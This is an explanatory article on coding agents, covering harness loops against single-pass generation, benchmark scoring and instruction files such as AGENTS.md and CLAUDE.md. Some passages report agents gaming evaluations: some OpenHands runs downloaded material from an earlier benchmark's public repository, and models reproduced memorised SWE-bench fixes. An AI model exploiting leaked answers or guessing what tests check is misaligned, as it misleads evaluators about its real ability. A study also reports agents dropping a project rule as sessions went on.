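# Agentic Coding Workflows: How Instruction Files, Feedback and Tool Use Change What a Single AI Agent Can Build

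## How a coding agent differs from one-shot code generation

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs commands, receives the results, and continues until it signals that the task is done. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Devin and the open-source SWE-agent among its examples. In one-shot generation, the older method, a person writes a prompt, the model writes its answer in a single pass, and the person finds out afterwards whether the code works.

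In both cases, the model only produces text. Its context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and most software projects are far larger than this limit. To act on a project, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool ("open file", "run command") and its inputs. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), carries out the call. The harness also supplies the standing instructions, determines which tools are available and how their results are returned, and shortens the history when it grows too long.

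*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how far coding agents have spread on GitHub, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the task and the history. It checks the reply for tool calls, asks the user's permission if a call is risky, runs the call, adds the result to the history and sends everything again. Because of this resending, the total text the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is one reason agents cost more than single answers.

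### One small bug, worked in the loop

Suppose an online shop has a function that works out how many pages its catalogue needs. It divides the number of products by the number per page, drops the remainder and adds one. A customer reports that a catalogue of 40 products, at 20 per page, ends in an empty third page. A developer pastes the report into a coding agent.

1. The model issues a search for "page" across the project. The harness returns a list of files, the model opens the likeliest one, and the faulty formula is now in its context window.
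2. The model edits the formula so that it divides and rounds up. Forty products now give two pages and 41 give three.
3. It runs the project's tests.
4. One test fails. For an empty catalogue it expected 1 page and got 0. The old formula, wrong as it was for 40 products, happened to give one page for none. The model opens the page template and finds that the "no products found" notice sits on page one, so with zero pages customers would see nothing at all.
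5. It edits again: round up, but never below one.
6. It reruns the tests, and they pass.
7. It replies with a short summary and no tool call, and the harness ends the loop.

The last step is the model's judgement, which can be wrong. Harnesses also limit time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models process), so some runs end before the model judges the work finished.

When a model is given the same bug to fix in a single pass, its prompt contains the customer's report and, if the developer included it, the file with the formula. The model writes the round-up version, which is the obvious repair, and stops. It doesn't see the template or the test for the empty catalogue, which already existed but weren't in the prompt. It also doesn't see the message "expected 1, got 0", which appears only when someone runs the new code. A strong model might still think of the empty catalogue and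 get the answer right, but it has to guess what an agent can look up or try out.

### Three meanings of "one-shot"

People use "one-shot" in several senses, and arguments about agents often confuse them. Here, "one-shot generation" always means the single answer without tools described above. But someone who reports that an agent built an app "in one shot" usually means that they typed one prompt to an agent with tools. The agent may have done a lot of reading, running and repairing of code in response. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, puts current benchmark tasks at tens or hundreds of tool calls each.

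The remaining meaning of "one-shot" is a scoring rule, pass@1, which scores the agent's only submission for each task. It doesn't limit how many times the agent runs its code before submitting. A looser rule, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that pass@k suits independent model samples that take little compute but is a poor fit for agents, because an engineer does not run an agent fifty times and pick the best result.

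Research on agent workflows therefore makes several different comparisons:

| Subject of the study | What the two sides are |
|---|---|
| Execution feedback | the same model with and without the ability to run code; in the extreme case, an agent against one-shot generation |
| Instruction files | the same agent with and without written project notes |
| Review and self-checking | the same agent with and without an extra check before it finishes |
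| Human correction | one prompt to an agent against a conversation with it |
| Long builds | different ways of carrying work from one stretch or session to the next |
| Model against workflow | different models in one harness, or one model in different harnesses |

Only the first row helps show whether a loop beats a single answer. A finding that an instruction file adds nothing, for instance, doesn't help answer that question, because both sides of the experiment were agents.

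### How benchmarks score the work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. The best known for coding agents, SWE-bench, takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects and pairs each with the change that human developers made to resolve it. It grades the agent's code with tests the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of these tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. In the shop example, the test with the 40-product catalogue would belong to the first set and the test with the empty catalogue to the second, so the single-pass repair would score zero.

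SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers screened in 2024 for clear descriptions and fair tests. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work at the command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests.

Studies usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes the hidden tests. They give differences between pass rates in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points, even though the agent solves a quarter more tasks. Because a model's output varies from run to run, careful studies rerun the same model, harness and tasks to measure how much the score varies by chance. The first Terminal-Bench leaderboard gave agents exactly one attempt per task in each run and, for most agents, averaged the score over several runs.

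An average can hide how dependable an agent is. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, report two further figures beside the pass rate. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ the chance that all three do. If c of n recorded trials on a task succeeded, then

Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

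where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a task with three successes in five trials. Its pass rate is 60%, its Pass@3 is 100% and its Pass³ is 10%. Someone who can recognise a correct answer among three will be happy with that agent, and someone who has to trust whatever comes out will not.

Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's own model, SWE-2, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 92.8% to 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but loses by 27.3% to 57.9% on version 4. The later version dropped tasks that models had come to solve routinely. Terminal-Bench also recalibrated each task's time and computing limits, so fewer runs failed only because they ran out of time.

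### The loop against the single pass, with the model held fixed

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is the classic comparison, though its scores are now out of date. It tested two models on all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks in two ways. In the one-shot condition, a keyword search picked out the files that best matched the problem report, and the model wrote a patch (a set of edits) directly from those. In the other condition, the same model worked in a loop inside SWE-agent, a harness with commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With the loop, the share of tasks solved rose from 1.31% to 12.47% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 3.79% to 10.46% for Claude 3 Opus. The average cost of a solved task rose more steeply. GPT-4 Turbo solved between nine and ten times as many tasks, but its cost per solved task rose about twelvefold, from $0.13 to $1.59. Claude solved not quite three times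 as many, and its cost per solved task rose about tenfold, from $0.25 to $2.59.

The agents' behaviour looked much like the shop example. They began by reproducing the bug or locating it in the code, and from the fifth turn on their two most frequent actions were editing a file and running Python. Yang and colleagues also tested a loop with only a plain Linux command line, on a 300-task subset. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of these tasks in the one-shot condition, 11.00% with the plain command line and 18.00% with SWE-agent's own commands. A little over half of the gain came with the plain command-line loop, and the rest came with SWE-agent's commands.

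The experiment cannot separate the effect of finding files from the effect of running code. The one-shot model saw only the files that the keyword search returned, so it probably failed when the search missed the right file. The agent could both find files and run code, so some unknown part of the eleven points comes from its ability to find files.

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small open models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with six harnesses. One harness, Agentless, is a fixed pipeline in which the model narrows down the fault's location in set stages and then writes a patch. Zhao and colleagues limited it to one candidate patch and removed testing, which brings it close to one-shot generation, though it still calls the model several times. The three models solved 39, 23 and 17 tasks with this pipeline, and 63, 51 and 54 with the best loop harness for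 each. But a loop that suits the model badly can do worse than the pipeline. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which solved 39 tasks in the pipeline, solved only 22 inside SWE-agent.

The study by Hamdi and colleagues comes closer to measuring the value of running code alone. Its 17 tasks ask for finite element programs, which calculate how solid structures bend, stretch and vibrate. Each prompt specifies the required calculation in full, so an agent has little to search for. Six models attempted every task five times in each of three setups: a single pass; SimpleAgent, a minimal harness that can only run Python and submit; and OpenHands, a general-purpose harness.

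| Model | Single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

Every model did better in SimpleAgent than in a single pass, but the gains ranged from 33 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 2.4 for GLM-5.2. Each score comes from 85 runs, so a gain of 2.4 points is two extra successes, which could easily be luck. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 70.6% to 80.6%, but the chance of all three succeeding stayed at about 38%.

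Kimi K3 did worse in OpenHands than in a single pass, partly because it ran out of tokens. On one task it succeeded in all five single passes, but used up its token budget in all five OpenHands runs without submitting anything. Across the six models, 83 of 510 OpenHands runs hit a token or time limit, compared with nine of 510 in SimpleAgent. These limits do not explain every loss. On another task, Luna went from five successes to none in OpenHands, although it finished and submitted every time.

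Differences in token limits and internet access complicate the comparison. The harnesses capped each reply at 30,000 tokens, while the single-pass runs allowed these models at least 128,000, which if anything put the agents at a disadvantage. But OpenHands had the advantage of internet access, and some of its runs downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. SimpleAgent had no internet access, so its column is the better guide to what execution adds.

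How much running the code helps also depends on which mistakes the results reveal. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tests models on writing scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program. Letting the models retry up to twice after an error message raised the share of scripts that ran from 70.2% to 97.4%. Most of the repairs fixed calls that did not match Blender 5.0's interface, which are easy to correct with the error message in view. But a script can run without an error and still put a chair's legs in the wrong place. When the same models worked inside full agent harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, their shapes matched the descriptions no better than those from a single prompt.

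### What SWE-bench Verified no longer measures

SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for two years, and much of the research on agent workflows still uses it, but it is no longer informative for the strongest models. On September 1, 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* page from Vals AI, a company that runs models on benchmarks, listed the top model at 97% and two more above 96%. Vals AI has retired the test for new models. The research group Epoch AI still publishes scores, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

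The benchmark has problems besides saturation. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use that name. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks, because those tasks were in their training data.

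The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. If that is right, a model working only from the problem reports should reach only about 84%. Scores of 97% suggest that models are recalling the expected answers or have become very good at guessing what the tests check, and neither is quite the skill a user needs. This is less of a problem when comparing two workflows that use the same model, because the model remembers the same answers in both. But when scores are already close to 100%, no workflow can improve them much.

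Passing tests is an imperfect measure of whether a patch is good enough to merge. The evaluation group METR (2026) showed active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects patches that the automatic grader had accepted, and found that the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin, turns that judgement into a score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June, with grading criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects. A solution that misses any blocking criterion gets zero, and the remaining criteria form a weighted score. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria and requires larger changes. Its prompts also specify less. Cognition contrasts them with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that states which features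 to leave out and the exact speed-up to reach. A FrontierCode prompt might mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a thorough agent should fix both. In the shop example, the search-results page might have its own copy of the bad formula. An agent that repaired only the catalogue could pass every catalogue test and still leave the bug in the search results.

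At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, against 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. These are weighted scores, not pass rates, so 45.5% does not mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. Cognition also sells a coding agent and enters its own model, which scored 23.9%, well down the list. Epoch AI labels the previous version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

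## Instruction files: contents, loading, upkeep and compliance

A coding agent starts each session with a fresh context window, so it loses whatever a developer explained in earlier sessions unless someone wrote it down. The usual place to do that is an instruction file, a text file in the project's repository that the harness loads at the start of every session. Most of these files are named either AGENTS.md, an open format that many coding agents read, or CLAUDE.md, the format of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic advises developers to add a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when they type the same correction as in the last session.

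Developers have several other ways to give an agent standing or one-off instructions, and they differ in when they take effect and in what carries them out:

| Form | When it takes effect | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | when the user types it, for the task at hand | the model |
| README (a project's introduction for human readers) | only if the agent opens it | the model |
| Instruction file | from the start of every session | the model |
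| Skill (a file of instructions for one kind of task) | when the model judges it relevant, or the user calls it by name | the model |
| Linter (a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it) | whenever someone or something runs it | an ordinary program |
| Hook (a command attached to a fixed event, such as a file edit) | every time the event occurs | the harness |

Claude Code inserts the text of CLAUDE.md into the conversation as a message, after its own standing instructions. The model will usually follow a line such as "never push to the main branch", but Claude Code does not enforce it. A setting that blocks the push command works every time. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to OpenAI's agent Codex, similarly recommends configuration settings and command rules for boundaries that have to hold, and AGENTS.md and skills for behaviour and style.

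### How the harness finds the files

Suppose the online shop's repository has an AGENTS.md in its top directory (the root) and a second one in the `payments` subdirectory, with rules for the payment code.

Codex looks for instructions once, when it starts, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It first reads a personal file from the developer's home directory, which applies to all the developer's projects. Then it goes from the root of the repository down to the directory where the developer launched it, and reads at most one file from each directory. If a directory contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads that and ignores the AGENTS.md beside it. It joins the files in this order, so the most specific instructions come last. It stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, or about 5,000 words, though developers can raise this limit.

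Claude Code also loads the files in the launch directory and in every directory above it, root first. If a developer launches Codex at the root of the shop's repository, it never loads the payment rules, even when the task is a payment bug. But Claude Code loads a subdirectory's instructions as soon as the agent opens a file there. A team that uses both tools therefore can't assume that both will load a nested file.

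Until recently the two tools didn't share a file format either. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2026, Claude Code still did not read AGENTS.md. Version 2.1.277 added support, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) dates that version to 18 September 2026. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the launch directory or above it. CLAUDE.local.md, a file for private notes, counts as a CLAUDE.md here, so a developer who creates one can switch off the team's AGENTS.md without noticing. A setting makes Claude Code read both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

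Projects that keep both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md can also link them. The line `@AGENTS.md` in CLAUDE.md makes the harness insert the full text of AGENTS.md, and inserted files can import further files, up to four levels deep. Imports help organize long instructions but don't save space in the context window. If CLAUDE.md instead contains a plain sentence such as "see AGENTS.md for conventions", the model sees AGENTS.md only if it opens the file.

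GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, accepts the widest range of instruction file names. It reads AGENTS.md at the root and in subdirectories, as well as CLAUDE.md and the equivalent file for Google's Gemini, according to GitHub's announcement *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

### What projects write in them

On 16 October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories for instruction files. Each had at least 1,000 stars, had changed within the previous 90 days and was written mainly in one of 13 programming languages. Of these repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root. The share was 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. By language, it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

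Instruction files are more common where developers already use agents. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 repositories to which coding agents had submitted changes. They found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half, though they also counted files in two older formats, one for Copilot and one for the code editor Cursor.

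AGENTS.md has overtaken CLAUDE.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier survey that drew on the same pool of agent-assisted projects, collected 922 CLAUDE.md files and 694 AGENTS.md files. In Zarzycki's census, 73.7% of the projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17.1% of those that adopted them from May 2026 on. Of the 2,388 projects with both files, 1,540 use CLAUDE.md only to point to AGENTS.md.

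Shanto and colleagues read the files and sorted their sections into the 16 categories that *Agent READMEs* introduced. The table gives the share of files with at least one section in each of nine categories.

| Category | AGENTS.md | CLAUDE.md |
|---|---|---|
| Building, running and installing | 87.1% | 71.2% |
| Dos and don'ts | 80.1% | 69.8% |
| Test commands | 79.5% | 62.1% |
| Repository structure | 77.5% | 68.3% |
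| Architecture and design | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| Commits and pull requests | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| Code style | 51.9% | 49.0% |
| Security and secrets | 36.3% | 29.9% |
| Ownership and contacts | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The files are mostly short. Counting a project's two root files as one text, Zarzycki found a median of 818 words, with a tenth of projects above 3,010. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and the rest are commands and pointers. Many rules are specific. Of the files with rules on describing a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review), 27.2% require a test plan, and of those with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require a particular format. But 74.0% of all instructions come without a reason. Projects disagree about whether an agent should disclose its part in the work. Rules on commit messages more often forbid crediting the AI than require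 it, while rules on pull requests more often require disclosure.

These topic figures are approximate. Zarzycki had Claude models split the files into 341,852 statements and label them, then checked 60 statements by hand. The hand labels matched the models' labels 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43–50% of the time on its subject area. The figures for adoption and length don't depend on these labels.

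Tools generate some of the text in instruction files. Claude Code's `/init` command examines a codebase and writes a first CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. The standard opening line of these generated files appears in 11.5% of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census. Because an agent worked out the contents from the code, another agent could probably do the same. Anthropic tells developers to refine the file with instructions that Claude wouldn't discover on its own.

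Estimates of how often projects update their instruction files depend on which edits a study counts. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. Shanto and colleagues report that 40.4% of files had only one recorded modification, but they counted only changes in a dataset of agents' pull requests, so they missed any edit that a developer made directly. Their data is more useful for showing how the files change, which is mostly by growing. Of the 5,396 section headings added or removed, 4,297 were added and 1,099 were removed.

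When a project keeps several instruction files, their instructions can come to differ. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in different files of the same repository. In 62 pairs, or 16.1%, an agent that followed one section would act differently from an agent that followed the other. Dawarich, an open-source app for recording location history, has an AGENTS.md that prescribes Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting and a CLAUDE.md that requires a rival tool, Biome. The 16.1% probably overstates the problem, because half of the 386 pairs came from files for different parts of a project, which may have good reason to differ. None of the pairs contained instructions that were impossible to follow together.

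### An example file, line by line

Anthropic's checkup command, `/doctor`, proposes cutting anything from a CLAUDE.md that the agent can derive from the code, such as directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews. It keeps pitfalls, rationale, and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults. More than two thirds of surveyed files have a section on repository structure, and by this standard most of those sections are candidates for removal.

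An AGENTS.md for the online shop that meets the same standard might look like this:

```
# Notes for coding agents

- While working, run `make test-fast`. The full `make test` calls our
  payment provider's test service, and the team shares 50 calls a day.
- Keep the misspelt column `adress` in the order export. The warehouse's
  software looks for that spelling.
- Don't fix bugs in `old_checkout/`. We switch it off in March.
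- Ask before adding a dependency. Our lawyer has to approve its licence.
- Before changing a page template, read `docs/templates.md`.
```

The agent would find both test commands in the project's build file by itself, but it can't find the limit of 50 calls, which is in a contract with the payment provider.

The line about the column name is the most valuable. From the code alone, `adress` looks like a typo, and a careful agent might correct it. The shop's tests would all still pass because the warehouse's software isn't in the repository, so the first sign of trouble would be parcels without labels.

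The code in `old_checkout/` doesn't show that the team plans to remove it in a few months. The line on dependencies also gives information that the code lacks, since a list of installed libraries doesn't show that a lawyer approved each one.

The pointer to `docs/templates.md` is the hardest line to justify, because an agent could find that document without help. The line is worth including only if the document contains something that the templates don't show and that the agent tends to miss.

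The file leaves out the programming language and the directory layout because the agent sees both within its first few commands. It also leaves out the rule that an empty catalogue still has one page. An agent got that wrong in the earlier example, but the existing test caught the mistake, and a test is a better place for the rule than the instruction file.

Four of the five lines give a reason, unlike most instructions in Zarzycki's census. A reason can help an agent handle cases the rule doesn't cover; for example, an agent that knows about the warehouse might leave the other columns of the export alone too. Zarzycki notes that nobody has yet established whether reasons change what agents do. All five lines also follow Anthropic's advice to make instructions concrete enough to verify, such as "Run npm test before committing" rather than "Test your changes".

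### OpenAI's short file and its upkeep

A file that gains a line after every mistake gets long. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes what happened when a team at OpenAI, which had Codex write all the code of an internal product, put everything into one big AGENTS.md. The team gave the approach up for four reasons:

- A very long file takes up room in the context window that the task, the code and the relevant documents need. The agent then misses important constraints or works towards the wrong ones.
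- When a file marks everything as important, the agent can't tell what matters for the task at hand.
- Rules go out of date. People stop maintaining the file, and the agent has no way to know which parts still hold.
- A program can't easily check one long text for gaps, outdated passages or broken links.

The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents. The knowledge is in a `docs` directory, with separate files for design decisions, product specifications, plans, security and other topics. The agent loads the short file in every session and opens the others when a task requires them.

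Splitting the text up also allows it to be checked automatically. The team's continuous integration (CI), the checks that run on every proposed change, tests whether the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to each other. To find mistakes that these checks can't, the team regularly runs what Lopopolo calls a "doc-gardening" agent, which compares the documents with what the code does and opens a pull request when they no longer match.

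Lopopolo reports no measurements comparing the old file with the new arrangement, so this is one team's experience, and the team works for the company that sells the agent. The complaint about outdated rules fits the survey data, in which additions outnumber removals by about four to one. A drawback of the short file is that the agent will miss a rule if it doesn't choose to open the right document.

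Teams without a documentation agent can use simpler tools for the same purpose. Claude Code has path-scoped rules, which are small instruction files that load only when the agent works on matching files. Its `/doctor prompt-audit` command checks for references to files that don't exist, instructions written for older models, and files that contradict each other. It then proposes edits for the developer to accept or reject.

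### Whether agents follow the instructions

Developers who put this effort into instruction files assume that agents will follow them. Whether agents do so is a narrower question than whether the files help them solve more tasks, because an agent can follow a rule perfectly even when the rule is useless.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured compliance with one rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The rule required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. After each session, a program parsed the code and checked the first line of each function. The comment is trivial to write, and no agent would add it by chance. In the sessions without an instruction file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions, and none had the comment.

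Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a website starter template. The agent got one of five tasks, from adding a small status page to building an analytics dashboard. McMillan varied four features of the instruction files and held the others fixed.

| Feature | Settings | Share of functions with the marker | Odds in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | about 10 to 1 |
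| Position of the rule | five places from top to bottom of a 250-line file | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | not established |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two nested files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | not established |
| A contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | about 19 to 1 |

None of the four made a statistically detectable difference. That alone is weak evidence of no effect, since an experiment can miss an effect that exists. For length and contradiction, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These clearly favoured no effect, which is the positive support listed in the last column.

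Position and number of files have no such support. McMillan concludes that the experiment rules out effects of more than about six percentage points for both, which seems too strong. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom lowered compliance by 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to 12 points. Putting the most important rule first does no harm and may improve compliance slightly.

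The result on length conflicts with Anthropic's documentation, which recommends fewer than 200 lines because longer files reduce compliance. McMillan's result is better supported, since the documentation cites no evidence, but the experiment tested only one easy rule in files of up to 500 lines. An agent might follow this rule in a long file and still break several of the forty others. The experiment also provides little evidence about OpenAI's objection that a huge file crowds out the task.

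The contradicting rule was fairly mild, since it banned comments inside function bodies in general and the agent may have taken the marker as a specific exception. Two files that name different formatters, as in Dawarich, are harder to read that way.

The task affected compliance far more than any feature of the instruction file did. Agents added the marker to 84.4% of functions when they built a button, 71.3% when they built a dashboard, and 45.1% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. The dashboard and sidebar tasks were about the same size, but only the sidebar task consisted of changing existing code. Agents may follow rules less reliably when they edit code than when they write it, but one editing task is too little to establish this.

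### Compliance over the course of a session

While looking through the results, McMillan also noticed that agents tended to leave out the marker more often as a session went on. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an agent complies 90% of the time, the odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. One function later they are 9 × 0.944 ≈ 8.5, which corresponds to 89.5%. The loss is hardly noticeable, but it compounds:

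odds after 14 more functions = 9 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 4.0

compliance = 4.0 / (4.0 + 1) ≈ 80%

So by this estimate an agent that starts at 90% is down to about 80% after 14 more functions.

The real trend is much less smooth. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still added the marker to 55% of the functions after that. There was no overall decline when agents added a login system, but on the dashboard task each further function multiplied the odds of adding the marker by 0.831. At that rate, by the same calculation, an agent would fall from 90% to about 40%.

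A trend this strong across more than 11,000 functions is unlikely to be due to chance, and it had the same direction on a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6. It is hard to interpret because McMillan found it after the fact, in an experiment not designed to explain it, and agents write different kinds of code early and late in a session. The agent included the marker at a high rate throughout in functions for whole pages and layouts, but on the dashboard the rate for smaller components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on. The agent may be losing track of the rule as the session goes on, or the later components may be of a kind where it forgets the rule more easily. An experiment that fixes the order of the work could distinguish between these explanations.

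The absolute percentages depend on the model and the project. With the same instruction file, Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7% of functions on the website template and 56.7% on the second, larger codebase. Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% on the template, although it is the more capable model. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% there, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning mode, and in a quarter of its sessions it asked a question and wrote no code. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which may well comply more often. Each session also had only one prompt. In longer conversations, compliance may drop faster, or the harness may remind the model of the rule by reloading the file.

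### Rules that must always hold

A compliance rate of 70% or 80% is good enough for a preference but useless for an audit. In McMillan's data, 756 of the 1,150 sessions that ran Sonnet 4.6 on the website template with an instruction file contained at least one function without the marker. The 460 sessions on the two small tasks produced only 82 such functions in total, so at most 82 of those sessions contained one. The agent therefore broke the rule at least once in at least 674 (98%) of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks.

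A better model would reduce this number, but not to zero. Even at 99% compliance per function, about one in seven sessions with 16 functions would contain an omission, assuming omissions are independent.

A linter can fully enforce a rule like this. McMillan's scoring program already does most of what the linter would need to do, since it finds every new or changed function and checks its first line. If a team ran such a program on each proposed change and rejected changes that failed, no function without the marker could get through. The agent could forget the rule as often as before, but it would get a list of the functions it missed, add the comments and try again.

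Lopopolo's team uses custom linters in this way for rules about logging, naming, file size and which parts of the program may depend on which others. When a written rule doesn't work well enough, the team turns it into code. It also writes the linters' error messages for the agent, with instructions for the repair. An ordinary linter in the online shop might report only that a column name doesn't match the expected list. A message in the style of Lopopolo's team would go further:

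```
order_export.py, line 41: column "adress" renamed to "address".
The warehouse's software needs the old spelling. Restore it here.
To correct what customers see, change the label in order_page.html.
```

The agent sees a message like this when it breaks the rule, however long the session has been running, and the message takes up no space in the context window until then. Lopopolo gives no figures for how well this works, but it doesn't depend on the agent's memory, which failed in McMillan's sessions.

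This depends on the linter running. If the only trigger is a line in AGENTS.md, the agent can still skip it. A hook can run the linter after every file edit, and CI can run it on every pull request. McMillan recommends both checks for rules that must hold throughout a long session, along with hooks that repeat the rule to the agent while it works.

Many rules require judgments that a linter can't make, such as whether an agent should have asked before adding a feature, or whether a log message contains a customer's personal details in an unexpected form. For such cases, OpenAI offers an automatic code reviewer that can apply a project's rules from AGENTS.md to a finished change. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes this feature, with examples such as keeping customer data out of logs. The reviewer is itself a model and can overlook a violation, but it reads the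 code with those rules in its context and doesn't have to write the code at the same time.

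## Whether instruction files raise success rates

The argument that instruction files raise success rates has four premises:

1. The agent lacks knowledge of the project that its tasks require.
2. The instruction file supplies that knowledge.
3. The agent uses what the file supplies.
4. Missing knowledge is what makes tasks fail.

An instruction file won't help an agent that fails because it can't get a difficult algorithm right, even if the file describes the project perfectly.

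### The ETH Zurich experiment

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, is the largest test of whether instruction files raise success rates. The researchers ran four combinations of harness and model on two sets of Python tasks. The first set, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects. None of these projects has an instruction file, so the researchers had each agent write one with its harness's own setup command. They built the second set themselves, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had already added instruction files. Each agent attempted these tasks with no file, with a model-written file and with the developers' file.

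| Tasks and file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9% | 56.6% | 47.7% | 31.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite, model-written | 58.7% | 54.4% | 47.6% | 32.4% |
| New tasks, no file | 73.2% | 65.2% | 54.3% | 45.7% |
| New tasks, model-written | 65.2% | 68.1% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| New tasks, developers' file | 70.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 53.6% |

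On average, model-written files lowered the pass rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. If the files had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large 87%, 37% and 21% of the time, respectively. The pass rate was about 4 points higher with developers' files than with model-written ones, and chance would produce a difference at least that large only 3.8% of the time.

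Gloaguen and colleagues drew a more negative conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, which McMillan cited in May 2026 as finding that instruction files tend to reduce success rates. In the current abstract, they conclude only that the files do not generally improve success rates, which fits the numbers better.

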